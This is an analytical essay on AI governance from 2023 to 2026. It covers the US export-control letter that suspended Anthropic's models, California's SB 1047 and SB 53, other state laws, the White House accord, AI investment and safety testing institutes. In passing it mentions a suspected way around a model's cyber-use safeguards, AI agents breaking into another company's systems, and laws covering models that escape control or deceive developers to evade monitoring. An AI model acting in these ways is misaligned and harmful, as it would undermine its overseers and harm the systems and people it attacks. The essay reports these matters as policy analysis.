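A government that already has the legal powers can act within hours. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department, according to the Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release*. The letter barred foreign nationals from using two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reports that the ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic staff, and that the company disabled both models for everyone that night.

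The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes this as the first known American use of export controls of this kind. Anthropic understood that the government was concerned about a possible way around the safeguards that limited Fable 5's use for finding weaknesses in software. The company called the problem narrow and said it had not received detailed written evidence. It restored access on 1 July, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, so the episode lasted less than three weeks.

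The letter restricted who could use the models but did not limit what Anthropic could train next. Stopping the training of a more capable system would probably need a different legal basis. Fast action can also be weak. Trump's September order renaming AI puts no obligations on companies, and the accord that technology leaders signed the same day is voluntary (Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, 2026). Such promises can still gradually change what people expect of a careful company.

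Legislatures sometimes move quickly after a shock too. Congress passed the Patriot Act about six weeks after the 11 September 2001 attacks, partly because officials already had many of its provisions in mind. A legislature could pass an AI law that quickly after an emergency if somebody had a draft ready. A temporary order slowing development could also give legislators more time, since the forecasts for 2027 assume that nobody slows development on purpose.

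If emergency powers could bring g back up to 5% despite short timelines, attention would lower risk by 0.6 points in the saturated race above. Few officials hold those powers, so their understanding of AGI would matter more than a change in public opinion that takes years. But the two fast American restrictions of 2026, the June letter and the November chip rule, kept AI from foreigners without slowing its development at home. An official who sees AGI mainly as a contest with China could just as quickly use the same powers to speed up American development.

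## What governance the attention of 2023–2026 produced

In 2022 neither the United States nor the European Union had a law written for the most powerful AI models. By December 2026 the EU was enforcing one, and California, New York and Illinois had each passed one. A measure is a clear gain from attention to AGI if it binds somebody, is still in force, and came about partly because of fear of AGI or extinction.

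| Measure | Did fear of AGI or extinction drive it? | Does it bind anyone? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter and extinction statement (2023) | Yes | No | No company paused |
| AI summits (2023–2026) | At first | No | Less and less about safety |
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Partly | Yes | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU rules for general-purpose models (2024) | Partly | Yes | Enforceable since August 2026 |
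| California's SB 1047 (2024) | Yes | It would have | Vetoed |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Largely | Yes | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | Largely | Yes | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 (2026) | Partly | Yes | Enacted |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 (2026) | Unclear | Mainly AI auditors | Signed in autumn 2026 |
| White House accord (2026) | Partly | No | Companies are setting it up |

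### Statements and summits

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training anything more powerful for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no company paused. Elon Musk, one of the signatories, had set up his own AI company, xAI, that month. In May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

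The extinction statement contained no specific demands, which is probably why company heads could sign it. But the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) cited it in an analysis that explained to members why SB 53 was needed and described a race to create AGI. The citation is unusually direct evidence of a link between a public warning and a law, though the analysis also lists many other reasons for concern, including deepfakes, cyberattacks and biological weapons.

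Britain hosted the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where 28 countries and the EU acknowledged that advanced AI could do catastrophic harm, and Britain and the United States announced institutes to test AI models. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks. France hosted the next one in February 2025 and called it the AI Action Summit. The American vice-president, JD Vance, said there that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety, and the American and British governments declined to sign the closing declaration. India hosted the AI Impact Summit a year later. The companies' promise in Seoul has probably mattered more than anything the governments signed, because California later made something similar compulsory through SB 53.

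### The first binding rules

Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 two days before the Bletchley summit. It required companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. The order also dealt with discrimination, privacy and jobs, so fear of AGI was only one of its causes. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Presidents can issue and revoke executive orders without Congress.

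SB 53, a failed bill in Utah and the main AI safety bill in Congress all use the order's threshold of 10^26 operations, though the order itself is no longer in force. The threshold doesn't bind anybody by itself, but it gave legislators who wanted to act later a ready definition.

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act before ChatGPT existed, mainly to regulate particular uses of AI such as screening job applicants. Negotiators worked out the rules for general-purpose models later, and much of their urgency came from ChatGPT's popularity. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to replace these rules with self-regulation, partly to protect European developers such as Mistral, but mostly failed. Developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations now have to evaluate them, reduce "systemic risks" and report serious incidents. They can follow a code of practice to show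 that they comply.

The Act's preamble lists loss of control among these risks, so people worried about AGI influenced the text, but most of the Act would probably exist without them. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue. The rules cover any model sold in the EU, including American ones.

### What happened to SB 1047

Scott Wiener, then a California state senator, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Before training began, a developer would have needed cybersecurity safeguards and a way to shut down the whole system, according to the committee's account. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill also provided for outside auditors and a new state board to oversee the rules.

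The state Senate passed the bill 32–1 in May (Fortune, 2024), and the heaviest lobbying came afterwards. Google warned that California would become one of the world's "least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, and more than 130 startup founders and the investor Y Combinator wrote in a letter that vague wording could "kill California tech" (Local News Matters). In the *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), NetChoice and its coalition partners objected that the bill regulated how developers build models instead of how people misuse them.

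The Nation (2024) noted that leaders of the companies fighting California's SB 1047 had publicly warned of catastrophe. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* found that every major AI company either was lobbying against the bill or belonged to a trade group that was, though members don't always share a trade group's position. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story* recounts that xAI eventually backed the bill and Anthropic came to favor it after legislators acted on its feedback, while OpenAI, Meta and Google stayed opposed.

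Some opponents appealed to international competition. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), an investment firm, told Wiener that the bill would weaken America's position as the global leader in technology. But most of the quoted objections were about investment and the cost of doing business, and companies would probably have raised them against any expensive rule. The dispute over the bill is therefore weak evidence that talk of AGI creates opposition to regulation. It is better evidence of a gap between how many people support AI rules and how much they care about them. Landon Klein of the Future of Life Institute, which supported the bill, told Pluribus News that the industry's campaign was out of proportion to public opinion, since polls showed broad support for AI safety rules.

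Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that small models might turn out to be as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered, and that the bill imposed strict standards on large models doing basic tasks. The first objection seems to call for a broader law and the second for a narrower one. But he agreed with Wiener that the state couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, and credited the bill with having "magnified the conversation" about threats from AI.

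### What SB 53 left out

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for a report on regulating the most powerful models. Wiener based SB 53 on their report, which was published in June 2025, and Newsom signed the bill exactly a year after the veto. The Office of the Governor of California justified the law partly by the federal government's failure to act (*Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025).

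| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Safeguards and a way to shut the system down | No such duty |
| Release | Forbidden if the risk was unreasonable | Allowed with a published report |
| Outside audits | Required | The developer describes any it uses |
| Oversight | A new state board | Existing agencies receive reports |
| Companies renting out computing clusters | Had to check what customers were training | No duty |
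| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, 30% for repeat offences | $1 million per violation |

If the computing for a model cost $1 billion, a first penalty under SB 1047 could have reached $100 million, a hundred times the maximum under SB 53. But SB 1047's largest penalties would have been for causing harm or an imminent threat, while SB 53's are for failing to publish a document, report an incident or follow the company's own plan.

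Legislators also weakened SB 53 before passing it. They dropped a requirement for audits from 2030 and lowered the maximum penalty, which had been $10 million. They raised the revenue threshold for the bill's stricter duties from $100 million to $500 million. They also allowed companies not to publish their assessments of models used only in-house, although companies must still send summaries to the state.

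The duties that remain are substantive. A large developer must write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. It may not make false statements about those risks or punish safety staff who report serious dangers. The definition of catastrophic risk includes a model escaping its developer's control, if this could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Its inclusion shows that the legislature was worried about more than deepfakes.

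But the law's duty to report incidents is narrow. A loss of control counts as an incident only if it causes death or injury. The AI agents that broke into another company's systems in July 2026 didn't hurt anyone, so the break-in probably would not have counted as a loss of control. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to escape monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. One of the year's most alarming AI incidents could therefore fall outside the reporting rules, even though legislators wrote the law with loss of control in mind.

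### Other states, and the return of audits

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's SB 53 and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. Developers will have 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California.

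Illinois then went beyond both states. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) reports that its law requires safety audits and that the AI break-ins helped prompt the wave of state laws. California's legislators had removed compulsory audits from SB 53 in September 2025, but in autumn 2026 Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which set up a process for validating AI auditors. The changes in Illinois and California are decent evidence that a disclosure law can be a first step towards stricter ones.

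Utah's HB 286, a bill much like SB 53, fared worse. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate's Republican leader that it considered the bill "unfixable". HB 286 had Republican support and passed a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Doug Fiefia, who wrote the bill, then beat a sitting state senator in the June primary by 69.5% to 30.5%. Many things decide a primary, but writing an AI safety bill clearly didn't ruin him with Republican voters.

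### The industry's turn in 2026

In 2026 some of the calls to slow down came from inside the industry, including an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" and Dario Amodei's September essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies coordinate how fast they advance, and that governments cooperate. Anthropic committed to the first of these, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

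Coordinating is harder because competitors who agree to slow down may be breaking antitrust law. Crowell & Moring notes that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI. Companies that want to slow down together might therefore need the government's permission.

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to monitor their models during training and use, to have an internal team check the monitoring, to hire an outside auditor, and to have a committee of independent directors review the results. The accord does not limit how powerful a model they may build or how quickly they may build it. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) finds no formal way of enforcing the accord, which Trump called "morally binding". The accord's text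 suggests only that turning the promises into law may make sense "over time".

On paper the accord goes further than SB 53 in one respect: the companies promised outside audits, which California does not require. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they agreed to hire auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January. But the accord may have weakened the case for a statute. Crowell & Moring describes the White House as choosing "self-policing" just as calls for regulation were growing. If so, public concern led the companies to make promises but also gave the administration a reason to offer something milder than a law.

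In June Trump ordered another voluntary measure, a scheme under which the government examines powerful models before their release. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the government has not published the rules and that smaller AI companies are unhappy about this. Without the rules, outsiders can't easily judge the scheme.

### Congress and the fight over state laws

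Congress has yet to pass a law on catastrophic risks from AI. According to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), published weeks before the midterms, Congress could plausibly pass only a weak measure on electricity costs, despite warnings of an existential threat.

Much of the federal effort has instead gone into preemption, or stopping states from making their own rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 against a ten-year ban on state AI laws. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court, and in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy under which federal rules would override some of them. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these actions is a statute. They may still have had an effect, since Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with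 a weaker law in May while xAI and the Justice Department were suing, before any court had ruled. That act was mostly about discrimination, but a law about AGI could face the same pressure.

The main bill on catastrophic risk is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. Its requirements include risk plans, independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The original bill would also have barred states from adding new duties in those areas, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). It would therefore have given most states stricter rules than they had, but stopped California and Illinois from going further.

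After the midterms, Trahan proposed letting stricter state laws stand. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), her new version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. This requirement addresses the central worry about AGI more directly than anything in SB 53. But Obernolte hasn't accepted the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

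She would then need other Republicans. Lau and colleagues put the Democrats' majorities at 56–44 in the Senate and at least 259–173 in the House. The bill would need four Republican senators to end a filibuster, and 11 Republican senators and up to 31 House Republicans to override a veto. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects this to favour a light-touch law. In *AI After The Midterms* (2026), Jones Walker expects Congress to rely more on hearings and its control of spending.

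More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write bills and to respond quickly when AI systems malfunction. Some incoming committee chairs are lobbying against a special committee on AI because they want to keep their own authority over the subject. On Baumgartner and Jones's account, competition between committees may be a good sign for people who want new rules.

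### Whether the laws changed anything

A supporter of public campaigning can point to how quickly this happened. Within four years of the pause letter, binding rules covered the largest developers in the EU and California, and New York's were about to follow. Several of these laws list loss of control as a danger, a subject few legislators had discussed in 2022. Later laws also built on earlier legislative efforts, even the vetoed SB 1047, because its veto led to the experts' report that SB 53 drew on.

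A sceptic can reply that no American statute in force prevents a company from training or releasing a dangerous model. The California committee describes SB 53 as a "very light-touch approach" that sets no particular standards. A developer could choose a lenient threshold for danger, publish it and comply with it. The California and New York bills also lost their strictest parts before the governors signed them.

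Both descriptions are accurate. Attention has probably made disclosure laws much more likely (g in the earlier accounting), but the risk these laws remove (r) is probably small unless stricter rules follow. The EU's rules could remove more risk, depending on how the Commission uses its new powers.

There is little evidence that the laws have changed what companies do. Anthropic supported SB 53 partly because the bill would "formalize practices" that it and other leading companies already followed. If that is right, the law changed little on the day it took effect. Anthropic also argued that competition might lead companies to cut back on safety work and disclosure. Something like this had already happened when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and took about three weeks to publish a safety report. SB 53 now requires large developers to publish such a report by the time of release.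 The law's main effect may be to stop standards from slipping, which is hard to observe.

In the clearest case of a government changing a developer's behaviour in 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls rather than these statutes. Anthropic disabled two models within hours of the department's letter in June. The Federal Trade Commission is likewise using older consumer-protection law to investigate several AI companies, and Baker Botts expects it to demand documents and testimony from executives.

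From January 2027, California's emergency services office must give the legislature an annual summary of the incidents that developers report under SB 53. The summaries will provide some direct evidence on the law, but because they will be anonymous and the law defines an incident narrowly, a low number could mean either that little went wrong or that developers didn't have to report what did.

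## How much of the acceleration of 2023–2026 attention caused

While legislators were writing disclosure laws, technology companies were spending several times as much on AI as before. The attention that produced the laws did a lot of harm if it also caused this spending, but very little if companies would have spent the money anyway.

### What sped up

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent roughly $150 billion on buildings and equipment in each of 2022 and 2023, then about $250 billion in 2024 and $410 billion in 2025. Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) reports that they plan to spend $720–740 billion in 2026, mostly on AI, and forecasts about $1 trillion in 2027. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, plans to invest $88.1 billion in 2026 and $278 billion in 2027, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*.

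More companies also say openly that they want to build AGI or something beyond it. Fortune (2023) reports that Elon Musk launched xAI in July 2023 to compete with OpenAI. Amadori and colleagues describe a marked increase in efforts aimed explicitly at superintelligence, including Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and a new laboratory at Meta.

Governments contributed more publicity than money. In January 2025 Donald Trump hosted the launch of Stargate, a plan by OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle to spend up to $500 billion of private money on American data centres over four years. Britain promised that month to increase its public AI computing twentyfold by 2030. The European Union soon announced a €20 billion fund for very large AI data centres, an amount the four big companies now spend in about ten days.

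Growth in spending is a poor measure of growth in capability. METR tracks the length of software tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. In early 2025 it found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 it put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, which would mean a seventeenfold increase in a year. Spending never grew nearly that fast, so either better algorithms and training methods explain much of the improvement, or the tasks overstate it.

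Capability was also rising before most of the attention arrived. OpenAI finished training GPT-4, the best model of 2023, in August 2022, three months before it released ChatGPT. Excitement over ChatGPT therefore can't have led to the funding for GPT-4's training, though it did help bring in money for later models. Nobody knows how much longer those models would have taken with half the money, so even if we could fully explain the spending, we wouldn't know how many months sooner they came because of attention.

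### Four sources of attention

Attention to AGI came from at least four sources: the success of ChatGPT and later products, promotion by AI companies, warnings about safety, and competitors' progress. A pension fund manager who bought shares in AI companies in June 2023 had probably tried ChatGPT and heard Sam Altman predict AGI. She may also have read that he had just signed a statement about extinction, and seen Google rush to release its own chatbot. If she bought because of ChatGPT, her purchase would still appear in a list of investments made after the extinction statement, so such a list can't show how much investment the statement caused.

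The sources also caused one another. ChatGPT's popularity prompted the pause letter, the letter brought more coverage of AI, and that coverage helped companies raise money. In *AGI Hype*, a forum contributor argues that the industry's talk of AGI, including uncontrollable AI, works partly as marketing and fundraising, but admits that nobody can prove what executives intend.

Some statements belong to more than one category. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has warned about AI for years, testified in 2026 at the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the first company to develop AGI "would have a very big advantage", according to ABC News. This is a reason to worry about one company having so much power, but an investor could take it as a reason to buy shares. Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI partly over safety, told investors that the companies with the best models of 2025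 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch, according to a pitch deck that Amadori and colleagues cite.

Separating the sources requires times, people or places where one was present without the others.

### Whether money followed products or warnings

Microsoft announced the first large deal, an investment in OpenAI reportedly worth $10 billion, in January 2023, two months before the pause letter. Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* reports that Musk testified he had asked Altman about the deal in late 2022. In May 2023, six days before the extinction statement, Nvidia forecast quarterly sales of AI and other chips more than 50% above analysts' expectations. Its customers must have ordered many of those chips, or at least begun planning to, before the pause letter.

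OpenAI was competing before ChatGPT existed. The programmer Simon Willison reproduces an email that Altman sent to OpenAI's board on 1 October 2022, proposing to release a small model that people could run on their own computers. Altman wanted to do this before another AI company, Stability, did, partly to make it harder for new efforts to get funding.

Total spending by the four big companies is less informative because it didn't rise until 2024. Companies take a year or more to plan and build a data centre, and by 2024 they had both seen ChatGPT and heard the warnings.

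The second half of 2026 offers a rough test of later warnings. Between July and October, break-ins by AI agents became public and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for a slower pace. By Fitzgerald's figures, the four companies' spending plans for the year barely changed, from $720–745 billion to $720–740 billion. Microsoft cut its forecast by $5 billion because suppliers were late, and Meta raised the bottom of its range by the same amount. The warnings had little visible effect in either direction, but companies had already signed most of the contracts for 2026, so their 2027 budgets will be a better test.

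The timing is fairly strong evidence that the warnings of 2023 did not start the surge. But those warnings could have enlarged it later, and much earlier warnings could have helped create the companies that started it.

### The reasons investors and founders gave

Executives at the largest companies mostly attribute their spending to customer demand. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said in October 2026 that "we still have demand that exceeds supply" (Chittum 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Amazon expects its cloud business to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Fitzgerald counted mentions of superintelligence in each company's results and found none for Amazon or Google.

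Executives have a reason to justify their spending by pointing to customers, whatever they believe, because shareholders don't want to hear that a company is spending $200 billion on a hunch about superintelligence. Mark Zuckerberg has voting control of Meta, so he can worry less about shareholders. He said in September 2025 that wasting a couple of hundred billion dollars would be unfortunate, but that being late to superintelligence was the greater risk. Meta accounts for about a fifth of the four companies' planned spending.

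Customer demand also depends partly on belief in AGI. In January 2026 Microsoft disclosed that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of its contracted future revenue. OpenAI can sign such contracts partly because investors think it might build AGI. Part of the demand Microsoft reports therefore comes from attention to AGI, though safety advocates didn't necessarily produce that attention.

Founders talked more about danger. Musk testified that OpenAI exists because Google's co-founder Larry Page called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans than about AI. Fortune (2026) reports that Musk and Altman spent weeks discussing their fears about AI before they founded OpenAI. Describing OpenAI's mission as sincere helped Musk's case that the company had betrayed it, but emails from the time support him on this point. In 2018 OpenAI's Greg Brockman wrote to him that it wouldn't matter who won if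 everyone died.

Stated reasons are decent evidence that expected revenue drove most of the spending by cloud companies and that fear of AI motivated OpenAI's founders. But they are weak evidence about how much either group would have done without its stated reason.

### Altman's remark about Yudkowsky

On 3 February 2023, Altman wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". Smoking Robot's *What The Hell Is This Photo Sam Altman Posted* (2023) quotes him as saying that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone took AGI seriously, and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Yudkowsky had said two months earlier that, as far as he remembered, he and Altman had never met, so his influence on Altman presumably came through his writing and the people it persuaded.

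Altman knew why he had helped to start OpenAI, so this part of his remark deserves some weight. But Yudkowsky was accusing companies like Altman's of endangering everyone, which gave Altman an obvious reason to tell him that Yudkowsky himself was partly responsible. Altman also suggested that Yudkowsky might deserve a Nobel Prize. *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology* (Farrell, 2025) treats this suggestion as Altman's real opinion, but Altman may have been teasing a man who had wanted the opposite result.

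The claim about DeepMind has better support. Millicosm's *Book Review*, which draws on Sebastian Mallaby's biography of DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis, recounts that Hassabis and Shane Legg went to America to raise money. Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky at the Singularity Summit, a conference for people who expected superhuman AI. Yudkowsky introduced them to the investor Peter Thiel, who became DeepMind's first backer.

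Altman's remark is therefore good evidence that Yudkowsky helped DeepMind and moderate evidence that he influenced OpenAI. "More than anyone else" is hard to take literally, given how much Google's researchers and chip designers contributed. The remark is not evidence about the effects of the warnings of 2023–2026, because Altman made it before nearly all of them.

### Places and fields with fewer safety advocates

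Public campaigns about extinction were much less visible in China than in the United States, but Chinese companies released dozens of large language models within months of ChatGPT's release. The hedge fund behind DeepSeek had bought about 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips before ChatGPT came out. In France, former Google and Meta researchers founded Mistral in the spring of 2023 and raised over €100 million within weeks, promoting open models and European independence rather than safety.

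These cases show that interest in AI can spread without safety advocacy once a product succeeds. But the Chinese and French companies were largely reacting to OpenAI, so their example can't show that the race would have started without it. The United States also has more safety advocates partly because it has more AI companies to worry about.

Other technologies provide comparisons that don't depend on OpenAI. In 2012 a neural network built by Geoffrey Hinton and two students won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Google, Microsoft, Baidu and DeepMind soon bid for the three researchers' tiny company, and Google bought it for $44 million. Three of the four bidders had no particular connection with people worried about AGI. American telecommunications companies invested more than $500 billion in the five years after 1996, without anyone telling them that the first company to build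 enough would gain power over the rest of the world. Much of the money went into cables for internet traffic that they expected to keep growing rapidly.

Both episodes show that a striking result or a fast-growing market can attract a lot of money without talk of AGI. They are only moderate evidence about 2023–2026, because the present boom is larger and investors may need a more ambitious story to justify it.

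### How early backers could have mattered

Advocates could have had a large effect with small sums if they acted when nobody else would. *Book review*, another account of the Hassabis biography, notes that Thiel was comfortable backing DeepMind in 2010 partly because it was a contrarian bet. Few investors want to back a company that most scientists think is silly, so if Yudkowsky had not introduced the founders to Thiel, DeepMind might have started years later or never.

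Each company then helped to produce the next. Google's purchase of DeepMind in 2014 frightened Musk into backing OpenAI, and in 2021 several OpenAI employees left to found Anthropic. Money from people worried about AI helped at each stage. *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?* lists early investments in DeepMind by Jaan Tallinn and Musk, a $30 million grant to OpenAI from Open Philanthropy, and $500 million for Anthropic from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. OpenAI's ChatGPT set off the boom, so advocates could be partly responsible for the investment that followed even if their warnings in 2023 influenced no investors.

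Some advocates accept this. Marginal Revolution's *EA, AI, and the rationality community* (2023) quotes two organisers in the AI safety community who thought it had played "a pretty substantial role" in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and would have felt better about a world without them. The economist Tyler Cowen, who wrote the post, was impressed by this influence and didn't share their regret. In the discussion of the original claim, one participant guessed that the movement had brought AGI about five years closer. At the 0.2 points of risk per month used earlier, five years would add 12 points, far more than any law so far has plausibly removed.

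### Why the money might have come anyway

Thiel's later decision to stop investing weakens the argument about DeepMind. By late 2012, the company had become too expensive and too mainstream for him. If AGI research was becoming mainstream only two years after he first invested, someone else might have funded a similar company by then.

Google also had the means to build powerful AI without DeepMind or OpenAI. Musk testified that in 2015 Google had all the money, computers and talent for AI (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Its researchers invented the transformer in 2017. Many leading researchers, including Hinton and Yann LeCun, had worked on neural networks for decades before anyone campaigned about AGI. As chips became cheaper, more people could afford to try training a large model on a lot of text, and anyone who tried would have noticed that bigger models worked better.

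Safety-minded donors also provided very little of the money OpenAI eventually needed. The $30 million grant was 0.3% of Microsoft's $10 billion. In 2026 Altman testified that switching to a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). The big four and Oracle also borrowed heavily, issuing $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). But the big four's ordinary operations brought in $498 billion over the same period, slightly more than the $496.7 billion they spent on equipment and buildings, as *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026) reports.

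A late start might also have delayed AGI less than it seems. If companies had begun training large language models eight years later because there were no advocates, they would have had much better chips and could have got through the early steps quickly, so they might have reached AGI only two years later. *The Counterfactual Quiet AGI Timeline* tells a story like this, in which DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic never exist and no one talks about AGI. Cloud companies introduce language models as dull office software. When someone eventually notices that larger models work much better, companies scale up very fast on modern hardware, with almost nobody studying safety. By the essay's own account, none of this is evidence, but it shows that a world without advocates needn't have had more time to make AI safe.

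Part of the argument depends on how cautious Google would have been without OpenAI. Google had a capable chatbot in 2021 and chose not to release it, but the available tests can't show how long it would have waited.

### A provisional balance for 2023–2026

Comparing the risk removed with the risk added can turn these disagreements into a range of estimates. The comparison below covers only what advocates did in 2023–2026, so it leaves out the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The numbers are again invented.

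Suppose advocates raised the chance of the new disclosure laws by 50 percentage points, and the laws remove one point of risk. Suppose they also raised the chance of a much stricter rule later by two percentage points, and that rule would remove 20 points. The expected reduction in risk is 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 points.

If attention from all four sources brought AGI 12 months closer, at 0.2 points of harm per month, and led developers to drop precautions worth another 2 points, the total harm is 4.4 points. If it brought AGI 24 months closer, the total is 6.8 points. Advocates are responsible for a share of this harm equal to their share of the attention. Positive numbers in the table mean advocates lowered risk.

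| Advocates' share of the attention | AGI 12 months closer | AGI 24 months closer |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| 10% | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| 30% | −0.4 | −1.1 |

The benefits and harms of advocacy cancel out at a share of about 20% in the first column and 13% in the second. The top row fits the view that investors responded almost entirely to products and revenue, and it matches the evidence on timing better. The bottom row is more plausible if company heads' warnings count as advocacy, or if talk of extinction convinced investors that AI must be enormously powerful. If the disclosure laws remove no risk, the benefit falls to 0.4 points and the values in the 10% row become −0.04 and −0.3.

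In the table, advocates have much more influence over laws than over investment. If they caused only 10% of the benefit as well as 10% of the harm, they would have removed 0.09 points of risk and added at least 0.44. So anyone who uses numbers like these to argue that advocates did good in this period has to explain why legislators listened to them more than investors did. There is some evidence that legislators did, since a California committee cited the extinction statement when it explained why the state needed SB 53, while Microsoft and Amazon explained their budgets by pointing to customers.

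## Governing AI quietly through experts and regulators

If safety advocates influence legislators more than investors, they might do better still by talking only to officials. Someone who joins a government testing team or helps write a technical standard can make AI safer without telling the public or investors anything about AGI. People who favour this approach want to avoid mass campaigns and instead persuade a few officials, help governments hire technical staff, and write standards.

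The science adviser could ask the minister for twenty engineers to check whether new AI models help people make biological weapons. The minister can agree without a view on who should build AGI first, so the request is unlikely to prompt a crash programme. It also gives the opposition little to campaign against. But security officials may still see it as a reason to race, and quiet proposals to the Biden administration still put off many Republicans.

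Quiet work could reduce risk more than a public campaign even if it does less to raise the chance of an effective rule. The hypothetical campaign described earlier raised that chance by five percentage points and lowered risk by 0.1 points on net. Suppose quiet work raises the chance by only one point, brings AGI three days closer and leads nobody to drop precautions. It would then remove 0.2 points of risk and add 0.02, for a net reduction of 0.18 points. But if it raised the chance by only a tenth of a point, it would add as much risk as it removed.

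### Testing institutes that depend on goodwill

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute dropped work on bias but still studies loss of control. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release. Several other national institutes, including the American one, use its free testing software, Inspect. Ten other countries have set up similar bodies, often with British help.

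The institute has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. According to press reports that Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite, the White House asked the leading American developers in September 2026 to withhold new models from Britain until US agencies had reviewed them. Britain got its access back after 17 days, but the episode showed that a foreign government could interrupt the institute's main work with a request.

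The American institute has fared worse. In June 2025, the Commerce Department dropped "safety" from its name and called it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*, the department told it to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, but did not include loss of control among the examples.

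The institute kept testing anyway, and by May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). That month it signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that it had also renegotiated its older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.

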